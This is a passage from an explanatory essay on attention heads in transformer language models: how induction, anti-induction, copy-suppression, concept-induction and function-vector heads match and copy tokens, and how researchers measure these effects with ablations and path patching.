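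To test the second step, McDougall and colleagues built a table of attention scores from the QK circuit. Each row used one token's unembedding vector as the query, to stand for a residual stream in which the model is predicting that token. Each column used one token's effective embedding as the key. If the head attends to whichever token the model is predicting, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, and it was for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

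There is another possible explanation for this result. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply looks for earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar table. The researchers therefore also built queries from embeddings, and ran the same comparison on a known duplicate-token head. The table below gives the median rank of the matching token among all 50,257 keys, where 1 is the best possible:

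| Query built from | Head 10.7 | Duplicate-token head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A token's unembedding (a prediction) | 1 | About 1,900 |
| A token's embedding (the current token) | 64 to 79 | 2 |

Head 10.7 responds best to a predicted token, and the duplicate-token head responds best to the current one.

When the researchers ran the model and recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the query that lies along each token's unembedding vector, they preserved just 25% of the head's effect on the predictions. They raised this to 61% by letting similar tokens count as matches and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Something else in the query therefore matters, but the researchers don't know what it represents. It tends to matter in the same cases as the unembedding part. In the sentences about Mary and John, the heads that predict a name supply both parts,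 so the unknown part may also reflect that prediction.

### What the 76.9% figure measures

McDougall and colleagues' headline result is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what head 10.7 does. They got this number by deleting everything else that the head does. Their copy suppression-preserving ablation applies two filters to the head's output:

- From each position the head attends to, it keeps only the component along the attended token's unembedding vector, and only if that component is negative.
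- It keeps this output only for the 5% of tokens in the context that the model is predicting most strongly at that point. For the rest, it substitutes an average.

The researchers then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The score is

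effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

where D_CSPA is the average divergence under the filters and D_MA is the average divergence under the baseline. If the baseline moved the predictions by 0.0100 and the filters moved them by 0.0023, the score would be 77%.

The 76.9% figure is the share of the head's direct influence on the predictions that survives when only copy suppression remains, not the share of tokens on which the head suppresses something. It also doesn't measure how the head finds those tokens, because the filters keep the head's actual attention weights. The 25% and 61% figures above are the relevant ones for that.

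The 76.9% figure also depends on the choice of measure. The filters preserve 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if we add up the changes in loss without letting gains and losses cancel. McDougall and colleagues also report that the filters preserve more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 scores highest. This makes 76.9% less impressive than it would be if ordinary heads scored near zero. The same caution applies to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which uses scores from this ablation to track copy-suppression heads through training.

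### What this predicts for repeated random tokens

In the earlier sequence K M T K M T, the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small raise the logit of M at the second K, so the residual stream contains a prediction of M by layer 10. A copy-suppression head then attends to the previous M, at position 2, and lowers M's logit.

Position 2 is also the induction target. The same thing should happen at the second M and the second T, so the head could get a high prefix-matching score. But it finds the target by a different route from an induction head:

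| At the second K | Induction head | Copy-suppression head |
|---|---|---|
| What the query encodes | The current token, K | The predicted token, M |
| What it matches at position 2 | The record that K came before | The token M itself |
| Effect on M's logit | Raises it | Lowers it |

The usual test can't distinguish prefix matching from copy suppression, because every earlier appearance of M in a repeated block is an induction target. A sequence such as C B … A B … A could distinguish them. At the last A, a prefix-matching head should attend only to the B that followed A, while a copy-suppression head should attend to both Bs. Another test would be to remove the earlier induction heads and see whether the later head stops attending to the target.

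Only part of this account has direct evidence on random tokens. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logit of the repeated token and reversed the sign, so that suppression gives a positive "anti-induction score". In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 had the highest score of all 144 heads. But the score doesn't measure attention. We can only infer, from the head's weights and its behaviour on other text, that it attends to B on these sequences and that it does so because earlier induction heads predicted B.

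These inferences are plausible. The next token changes at every position, so a head that consistently suppresses the correct one must get information about which token it is, and this head's OV circuit suppresses what it attends to. However, the current position also contains the prediction of B. A head that attended to the current position and wrote the negative of that prediction would also get a high anti-induction score without being an anti-induction head.

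### Negative name movers

The sentences about Mary and John provide better causal evidence. Wang and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its logit. They called these heads negative name movers because the ordinary name movers attend to the same name and raise its logit. They speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes.

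If copy suppression is the right explanation, the negative heads should attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the input the negative heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on sentences with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. An earlier prediction therefore affects where these heads attend, at least for names.

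This dependence complicates experiments that remove heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads started to copy "Mary", and the negative heads had less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for removing the name movers to the two negative heads. Head 10.7 even began to raise the preference for "Mary" slightly, perhaps because it was now suppressing "John". Removing an induction head could similarly understate its contribution if a later head stops suppressing the same token.

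Suppressing a name can help a model give the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, which helps by suppressing the repeated name, "John". *Copying Before Suppression* also reports heads in three Pythia models that attend to the repeated name and suppress it. Replacing the output of the most important such head in each model with its average reduced the right name's logit advantage by 2.66 in the smallest model, and by 1.76 and 1.59 in the other two.

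### Suppressing a false statement

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also appear in research on how models handle false statements. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in", induction favours "Rome" because it followed the same words earlier, while the model's stored knowledge favours "Paris".

With prompts of this kind, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that the two heads attend mainly to the false answer and lower its logit more than any other heads in GPT-2 small. Together they provide about 70% of the attention heads' total push towards the true answer. The model gave the true answer only 4.13% of the time, and disabling both heads cut this to 0.65%. Because the false answer is an induction target, this comes close to demonstrating anti-induction in ordinary language. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) replicated the main result, confirmed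 that these heads promote the true answer by lowering the false token's logit, and found the effect similarly concentrated in a few heads of Pythia 6.9B.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) hypothesizes that the heads suppress copying in general rather than detect falsehoods, so they would also suppress a true statement in the prompt. It cites an earlier experiment on Pythia-1.4B in which researchers strengthened the heads that support the true answer. The share of factual answers never exceeded 20%, which would be surprising if the heads could pick out false statements. Copy suppression also predicts that the heads would suppress true statements, since none of its three steps depends on whether the predicted token is true.

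### How lowering the right answer can lower the loss

On repeated random tokens, B is the correct next token, so suppressing it can only make the prediction worse. Training would still favour a suppressing head if copying gives the wrong token often enough in ordinary text.

Suppose the model gives a token probability p, the token turns out to be correct a fraction q of the time, and a head lowers its logit by δ. The other logits stay the same, so the total that softmax divides by shrinks by a factor of 1 − p + pe^(−δ). Every other token benefits from this, while the suppressed token also pays the cost δ. The average change in loss is therefore

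qδ + ln(1 − p + pe^(−δ))

For very small δ, this is roughly (q − p)δ, which is negative when the model is overconfident about the token. The more the head suppresses the token, the more often the token has to be wrong for the suppression to help.

In the earlier example, suppose "love" has a probability of 50% and "war" has 30%, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1. "Love" then drops to 27% and "war" rises to 44%. The loss falls by 0.38 if "war" is correct and rises by 0.62 if "love" is correct. The head therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is correct less than 38% of the time.

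Suppressing a correct token raises the loss least when the model is very confident in it. If a token has a probability of 99%, lowering its logit by 1 reduces that to about 97%. This raises the loss by 0.017 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.98 when it isn't, so the head reduces the average loss if the token is wrong more than about 1.7% of the time. On a long random repetition, where the model is nearly certain of B, an anti-induction head may raise the loss very little.

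Head 10.7 lowers the average loss, but McDougall and colleagues found that it hurts almost as many predictions as it helps. They also found that it makes the model's predictions more spread out, as hedging would. They report that the head reduces overconfidence, but also that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so one of these statements seems to have the direction wrong.

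The benefit to a trained model doesn't explain why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories: they might curb overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier layers, or cancel a tendency to predict the current token again. That tendency arises when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The Pythia models use separate matrices and still contain copy-suppression heads, though weaker ones, so the third theory can't be the whole explanation. "Copying Before Suppression" gives the second theory some support, because copying heads in its models already favoured the wrong name at a stage when the suppressing head was barely active.

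### Do all anti-induction heads work this way?

To test whether copy suppression explains anti-induction more generally, McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia. They compared each head's anti-induction score on random tokens with how much it suppressed the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary. Among heads that suppressed the correct token in both tests, the two scores were strongly correlated. This correlation is good evidence for a shared mechanism, because the tests have little in common except that the predicted token appears earlier in the text.

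But the correlation covers only heads with positive scores on both tests, so it leaves out any head that suppresses in one and copies in the other. Such heads would be the strongest evidence against a shared mechanism. A second comparison, which measured suppression on ordinary text instead of the name task, is more reassuring because it found no heads with clearly opposite behaviour. It did find some heads that show only anti-induction and others that show only copy suppression.

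Heads that show only anti-induction are hard to classify, because neither score shows what the head's query is matching. Some might match prefixes and have an OV circuit that lowers the logit of whatever token they attend to. Others might be copy-suppression heads that respond only to very confident predictions, which are more common in repeated sequences than in ordinary text.

The mechanism has less support outside GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test that uses a predicted token as the query in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppress the right name, so prediction and attention match in more than one model. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the strongest copy-suppression heads had much smaller direct effects, and some suppressed tokens in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. The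 name task no longer divided the heads into positive and negative ones. The researchers suggest that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads, and say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in other models.

McDougall and colleagues treat the heads that Olsson and colleagues noticed as examples of the same phenomenon. This may be right, but those heads are in Anthropic's own models, which the comparison didn't include, and the heads' effect on B's logit hasn't been measured.

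## Which heads attend to the target but write something other than the token?

An anti-induction head has a clear negative effect on the logit of the induction target. Other heads attend to the target and have a direct logit effect close to zero, which could mean three things:

- The head writes nothing that the model uses.
- The head writes information for later attention heads, for example about where they should attend.
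- The head writes the token's meaning, and later layers have to turn it into a word.

The direct logit effect can't tell these apart, because it leaves out every later layer and covers only one position. A head adds its output to the residual stream at its current position, and that output can change the prediction at a later position only if a head in a later layer moves it there. The first head's direct effect on predictions at later positions is therefore exactly zero, even when its output is useful for them.

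### Letting the later layers respond

To find indirect effects, researchers change a head's output and control which later parts of the model can respond. Wang and colleagues introduced a method called path patching for their sentences about Mary and John:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head under study its output from the changed version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP layers and layer normalisation respond.
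3. Record what arrives at a chosen receiver, such as the values of a particular later head or the end of the residual stream.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver changed, and let everything after it respond normally.

The resulting fall in the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" measures how much the model depends on that path. When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, Wang and colleagues call this the head's direct effect. Their term is broader than the direct logit effect used so far, because it includes the head's influence through the MLP layers.

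Olsson and colleagues instead removed heads, and described two ways to do it. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets all later computation change in response. A pattern-preserving ablation records the attention patterns in a normal run, then removes the head and forces later heads to keep those patterns. The two should give very different results for a previous-token head. If the patterns are fixed, the induction head that depends on the previous-token head still attends to the right place, so the removal does little damage.

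Together with the direct logit effect, this gives four measurements:

| Measurement | Later attention patterns | Later heads' outputs | Later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit effect | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Path patching to the logits | Fixed | Fixed | Respond |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Fixed | Respond | Respond |
| Full ablation | Respond | Respond | Respond |

Suppose four invented heads each attend to the induction target. The first has no effect on the right answer, and each of the others adds 2 to its logit by a single route. The measurements would come out like this:

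| What the head writes | Direct logit effect | Path patching to the logits | Pattern-preserving ablation | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A meaning that MLP layers decode | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Information that later heads pass on | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Information that steers later attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Real heads can use several routes at once, so their results would be less clear-cut. If a head wrote a meaning that later attention heads decode, its results would also look like the third row. These measurements can therefore narrow down the route, but they don't always show what the head wrote.

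A row of zeros is not conclusive either, because other heads can compensate for the missing one, as they did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. The effects of removing several heads together can also cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) tested heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the labels of the examples in a prompt. Removing the eight heads that supported the right label lowered its log-odds by 0.25, and removing the six that opposed it raised them by 0.29. Removing all 14 had almost no net effect.

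A large effect can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head may change the input to an MLP layer enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Path patching is less prone to this problem because it replaces the head's output with its output on a similar sentence instead of with zero.

### Induction heads that help to find a name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2 small work at the second "John". They attend to "went", the token after the first "John", which is the induction target. Ordinary copying would predict "went" again. Both heads pass the tests for prefix matching and copying on random tokens, but here they help the model to answer "Mary" several tokens later. According to Wang and colleagues, it works like this:

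1. At the second "John", the two induction heads attend to "went", and two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John".
2. At the final "to", four heads that the researchers call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and pick up what the earlier heads wrote there.
3. The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".
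4. The name movers copy "Mary".

The researchers found these steps by path patching backwards from the logits. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through the name movers' queries, and patching all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The researchers then looked for earlier heads that acted through the values of these four heads, and found four that mattered at the second "John". Two were the duplicate-token heads, and the other two were induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Patching the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "went" led back to two previous-token heads, so the attention half of these induction heads follows the standard mechanism.

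The induction heads also make a large difference to the answer. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only the heads in their proposed circuit and replaced the rest with averages. They then removed 5.5, 6.9 and two heads with a blurrier induction pattern, 5.8 and 5.9. This left "Mary" with a logit advantage of only 0.97 over "John". Putting back 5.5 alone raised it to 2.12, and putting back 6.9 alone raised it to 1.46. (When Yamagiwa and colleagues revisited the labels, 5.5 and 6.9 stayed on their list of induction heads but the two blurrier heads did not.)

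It is less clear what the two heads write, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it is mainly the position of the first "John". They replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much damage, so the name itself hardly matters.

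But this doesn't rule out ordinary copying by the induction heads. The researchers altered the position information by swapping the names in the first clause, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store". The token after the first "John" is now "and" instead of "went". An induction head that copied the token it attended to would therefore also write something different, and the S-inhibition heads could use "and" or "went" to determine which name to avoid. The experiment also changed the duplicate-token heads, so it doesn't isolate the induction heads.

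A further test doesn't settle the question. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, the logit advantage of "Mary" barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). This suggests that the signal doesn't depend on absolute position, but neither would a copied "went". Patching only heads 5.5 and 6.9, in sentences where the same token follows both names, would be a better test. The researchers say they did not investigate how the mechanism works.

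A different method also supports this route. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split weight matrices into small components that each read one direction in the residual stream and write another. Without using labels from the known circuit, they found an induction component in head 5.5 that feeds S-inhibition head 8.6. The arrangement also seems to exist outside GPT-2 small, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same roles for heads in Pythia-160M, including three induction heads that attend to the token after the subject's first appearance.

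Heads 5.5 and 6.9 could also be copying. At the second "John" they may raise the logit of "went" for the next prediction, while a later head uses the same output to predict "Mary" at the end of the sentence.

### A head that follows a translation

The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found matches prefixes strongly but has a low copying score. They gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, followed by its French and German translations. At each point in a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. The attention pattern is roughly diagonal but not straight, because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens each word takes.

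The head doesn't always directly raise the logit of the word it attends to, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Over the whole text, though, its direct effect favours the correct translation.

The guess is plausible because the head is in layer 7 of 40 and attends to an English word when the output should be German. If the head copied "temple", the word would still have to be translated into "Tempel". An earlier layer may have converted "temple" into a meaning that the languages share, which the head then moves to the current position for later layers to express in German.

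But nobody has tested this on the head. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and the measure in their visualisation covers only the direct path. A near-zero direct logit effect on some words could also mean that the head contributes nothing to them. Path patching to the logits would show whether MLP layers turn the head's output into the right word, and a full ablation would show whether the translation depends on the head.

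### Concept induction heads

Feucht and colleagues have better evidence for heads that write meanings. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. In the phrase "the false azure in the windowpane", for example, the last word consists of three tokens, "window", "p" and "ane". When the phrase is repeated and the model reaches "in the", a token induction head attends to the earlier "window". A concept induction head attends to "ane", because models tend to store the meaning of a word at its last token.

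A concept induction head often attends to a position after the induction target. The two positions are the same when the word is a single token, and some heads attend to both. For example, head 13.23 in Llama-2-7b, one of the main concept copiers, has an attention score of about 0.2 for the next token.

Feucht and colleagues measured attention with two scores. The next-token matching score is the value-weighted version of the prefix-matching score described earlier. The last-token matching score measures attention to the last token of a multi-token word in the same way.

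They also gave each head two causal scores. The token copying score is the one described earlier, in which they transferred a head's output from a prompt with a repetition to one without. For concept copying, the repeated sequence ends in a multi-token word with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on. They transferred the head's output at the position just before the word, but measured the probability of its second token:

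concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the transferred output) − P(c₂ without it)]

The model predicts c₂ one position after the place where the head's output was changed, so a later head has to carry the information forward. The concept copying score is therefore an indirect effect.

The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, so a single head barely changes the probability of c₂. As a control, the researchers measured the same effect on the second of several random tokens. In all four models they studied, the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, which suggests that these heads do more than copy a list of tokens.

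The ablations are more convincing. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and then most of a matching list, such as translations into English, and asked for the last entry. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of each type with averages. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| | Token induction heads | Concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Main attention target | The next token | The last token of the next word |
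| Correlation between causal score and attention score | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Tasks that suffer without these heads | Copying nonsense tokens | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
| Tasks that survive without them | Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Copying nonsense tokens |

Copying a list of English words still worked after either ablation, presumably because either type of head can do it. When the researchers removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a literary sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. Llama-3-8b, with the same number removed, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

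The division is sometimes less clean. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token induction heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but note that this model was trained on far less text than the others, so the two mechanisms may be partly fused. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept induction heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words, where both types of head should attend to the induction target.

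To find out what concept induction heads write, the researchers ran the model on a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and saved the outputs of the top 80 of these heads. They then inserted those outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the word's meaning while the rest of the prompt determined the language.

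This is good evidence that the output isn't specific to one language, but it doesn't quite prove that later layers decode it. The heads might directly raise the logits of the words for "child" in several languages, while other heads raise the logits of Chinese words in general. The Chinese word for "child" would then have the highest logit because both groups of heads raise it. Path patching from these heads to the logits, with all the later layers held fixed, would separate the two explanations, because the effect should disappear if decoding is necessary.

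### Function-vector heads

A head can also write information about which task the prompt calls for. Suppose a prompt contains ten pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", followed by "wet:". Some heads write an output that encodes something like "give the opposite". If researchers add up these outputs and insert the sum, called a function vector, into a prompt without examples, the model often still gives opposites. The heads that contribute most to the function vector are called function-vector heads.

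Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, inserted the average, and measured how much it helped the model produce the right answer.

This score includes effects through all the later layers. The induction score, by contrast, is the attention-based score described earlier, so it doesn't measure what the head writes.

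In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, the typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. Many heads therefore give the induction target an unusual amount of attention and also carry information about the task. (Some function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training.)

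Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads this way reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads.

When they repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot. They conclude that induction heads had seemed important for few-shot tasks mainly because some of them are also function-vector heads.

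Their second measure, which Olsson and colleagues used for in-context learning, gave a different result. It is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as the models got larger. Heads that look useless on one test can therefore matter on another, so a head should count as writing nothing useful only if removing it makes no difference on a wide range of text.

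Later work supports both findings. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt performance more on tasks with examples, while removing induction heads did more to reduce how much the model improved over the course of a text. When larger fractions of heads were removed, the two unusual models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the relative importance of the two types of head also varies with the architecture.

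I would still be careful about concluding that induction heads matter little for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads for their effect on the answers to tasks similar to, but separate from, those in the test. They selected induction heads only for where they attend on random tokens, so I would expect the function-vector heads to do better. Ranking induction heads by a causal score, such as the token copying score of Feucht and colleagues, would make the comparison fairer.

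Sparing the overlapping heads also excludes the ones that interest us most, because a head that attends to the induction target and writes information about the task belongs to both groups. Yin and Steinhardt's results show that such heads probably matter, but not whether the task information they write comes from attending to the target.

#### How the task information reaches the answer

Function vectors are an example of information that later heads need. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on sequences that follow an abstract rule, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Inserting a function vector raised this to 86%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.5%. Disabling nine later heads that read out the answer removed most of the gain, reducing accuracy with the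 function vector to 13%. For the rule ABB, the function vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, and disabling the same heads reduced it to 29%.

A related type of head has a direct effect on a token other than the one it attends to. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the pattern calls for 7. At the last equals sign, the induction targets are "3" and "5", because they followed the earlier equals signs. Six heads in Gemma-2 9B attend to these earlier answers, but they write parts of the rule "add one" instead of raising the logits of "3" and "5" as an ordinary induction head would.

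For example, one head favours the number one above the correct sum, and another favours all digits greater than the sum. Adding the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones produces the whole rule. The structure otherwise resembles ordinary induction, because the six heads depend on earlier heads that attend from each answer to the equals sign just before it.

To test whether the six heads were necessary, Ye and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from a prompt with ordinary addition. Accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to giving correct sums every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. In Llama-2, the corresponding heads were in layers 29 to 31 and did not overlap with the function-vector heads that earlier researchers had found, all before layer 20.

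These heads would be easy to misclassify. A high prefix-matching score would suggest induction, and a low copying score on these prompts might suggest that they do nothing. They do have a direct effect, but a researcher has to look at the right token to see it.

### Is indirect copying still copying?

The definition by Olsson and colleagues doesn't specify how a head must raise the attended token's logit, so it allows indirect copying, in which the head acts through later layers. But their copying test covers only the direct path, so it can't detect indirect copying.

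There is good reason to prefer the broader reading. The route makes no difference to the prediction, and requiring a direct effect would exclude some early heads just because of their position in the model. Feucht and colleagues' token copying score already counts effects by any route.

An indirect increase in the target's logit doesn't show that the head copied anything. Suppose a head only writes a signal that the text is repeating, and a later induction head responds by attending more strongly to the target token, B. Removing the first head would lower B's logit, even though the first head's output contains no information about which token B is. Calling this copying would make the term cover almost anything that helps a model repeat itself.

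A better test would be the value swap from "Copying Before Suppression", with the model's prediction as the outcome. The swap keeps the head's attention fixed but replaces the value vector at B's position with the one the head would have there if the token were C. If the prediction changes to C, the head was passing on the token's identity, by whatever route. If the prediction is still B, the head was doing something else.

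By this standard, the reply works only in some cases. It works fairly well for concept induction heads, because changing the meaning they carry changes the word the model produces. But these heads copy a meaning, so they raise the logit of the attended token itself only when the context calls for the same word in the same language.

The reply doesn't work for heads 5.5 and 6.9 in the sentence about Mary and John. Even if they copy "went" to the second "John", they support the answer "Mary", which they don't attend to. The reply also fails for heads that write a task or a rule such as "add one". No one has yet done the experiment for the translation head.

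## Are matching and copying learned separately?

The evidence so far suggests that training builds matching and copying as two parts that work together, rather than as a single mechanism that researchers describe in two ways, although each part is hard to learn until the other is partly learned. Anti-induction heads show that a trained model can contain matching without copying, but they don't show how the two parts develop in an ordinary induction head.

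### Supplying one half by hand

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a labelling task. Each sequence contains an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second image, its label, and then one of the two images again. In a sequence such as A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The labels are reassigned at random for every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The model has to attend to the label that followed the earlier A and output it, as an induction head would.

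There are five possible labels, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The model first got stuck at about 50%, because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one went with A. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

At the 50% plateau, the model already does a kind of copying without matching, since it favours labels it has just seen. However, first-layer heads contributed to the predictions early in training but not at the end, so the early copying may have come from different heads than the later induction.

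To study the halves separately, Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations throughout training, a method they call clamping. Freezing trained weights would have been simpler, but models with different random starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. The researchers kept one second-layer head, switched off the others, and supplied each half as follows:

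- **Matching.** They set the head's attention to 1 on the right label and 0 everywhere else, so the model only had to learn what to write.
- **Copying.** They used the head's raw attention scores for the two labels directly as the logits of those labels, so the model only had to learn where to attend.

They also supplied the first layer's part of the work, alone or together with copying:

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
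|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying in the second layer | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
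| The first layer's contribution and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to a smooth curve |
| All of matching | Copying | A smooth curve with no plateau |

When the researchers supplied copying, the model still learned to match, although the head's own OV circuit had no effect on the loss and so received no gradient. A head can therefore learn the attention pattern of an induction head without learning to copy, at least when something else turns its attention into a prediction.

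Changing the data also affected matching and copying differently. With more kinds of image, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't. With more labels, copying took much longer but matching didn't. Either change delayed the complete induction head. This is the study's best evidence that matching and copying are separate, because if they were one mechanism, we would expect anything that slowed one to slow the other.

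The task is very different from language modeling, with only five labels compared to the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads by making copying harder, but they didn't test this on text.

### Why each half waits for the other

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which three learned quantities multiply together. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is

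L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Here a stands for the information from the first layer, b for matching and c for copying. Gradient descent changes b at a rate proportional to ac(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.01, the initial rate is about 0.0001. If we instead set a and c to 1 and start b at 0.01, the initial rate is 0.99, nearly 10,000 times higher, and b approaches 1 along a smooth exponential curve. If c is 0, b doesn't change, because attending to the right token doesn't improve the prediction when the head writes nothing about that token.

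Matching and copying can be separate parts and still seem to arrive together. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary training run, gave each a perfect attention pattern, and measured the loss. By this measure, copying appeared abruptly, even though it develops smoothly when matching is available from the start. The prefix-matching and copying scores also jumped together in Aoyama and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which is therefore compatible with two separate parts.

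### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025; titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying* in an earlier version) describes a language model trained without a reward for copying. This model, called Hapax, and an ordinary model were trained on the same text, and each had a billion parameters. Hapax's loss left out every token that induction could predict. If the text contains K M and later K M again, the second M stays in Hapax's input, but predicting it doesn't count towards the loss. This rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

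After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Hapax. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens didn't cause the drop. By the end of training, at 19,900 steps, Hapax's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at 5,000 steps.

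Some copying may have returned because the rule only covers exact repeats. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, so training can still reward a model for copying one as the other. A stricter version of Hapax, which also leaves out pairs of similar tokens, ended 89% below the ordinary model.

#### Which abilities remained

Şahin and colleagues tested the models on tasks with five examples in the prompt. Here are some of the results, as percentages:

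| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Find the person's name in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Average of 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same 34 tasks, when no example has the right answer | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Hapax did worse than the ordinary model on most tasks where the answer is in the prompt, but about as well on tasks that call for a new answer. Function-vector heads also still formed. But the last row of the table may make Hapax look better than it is. When the task is to label a text as positive or negative and no example has the right label for that text, all five examples have the opposite label, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage. Hapax scored 36.8% on this version of the task and the ordinary model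 2.7%, but with normal examples Hapax scored 17.4% and the ordinary model 64.6%.

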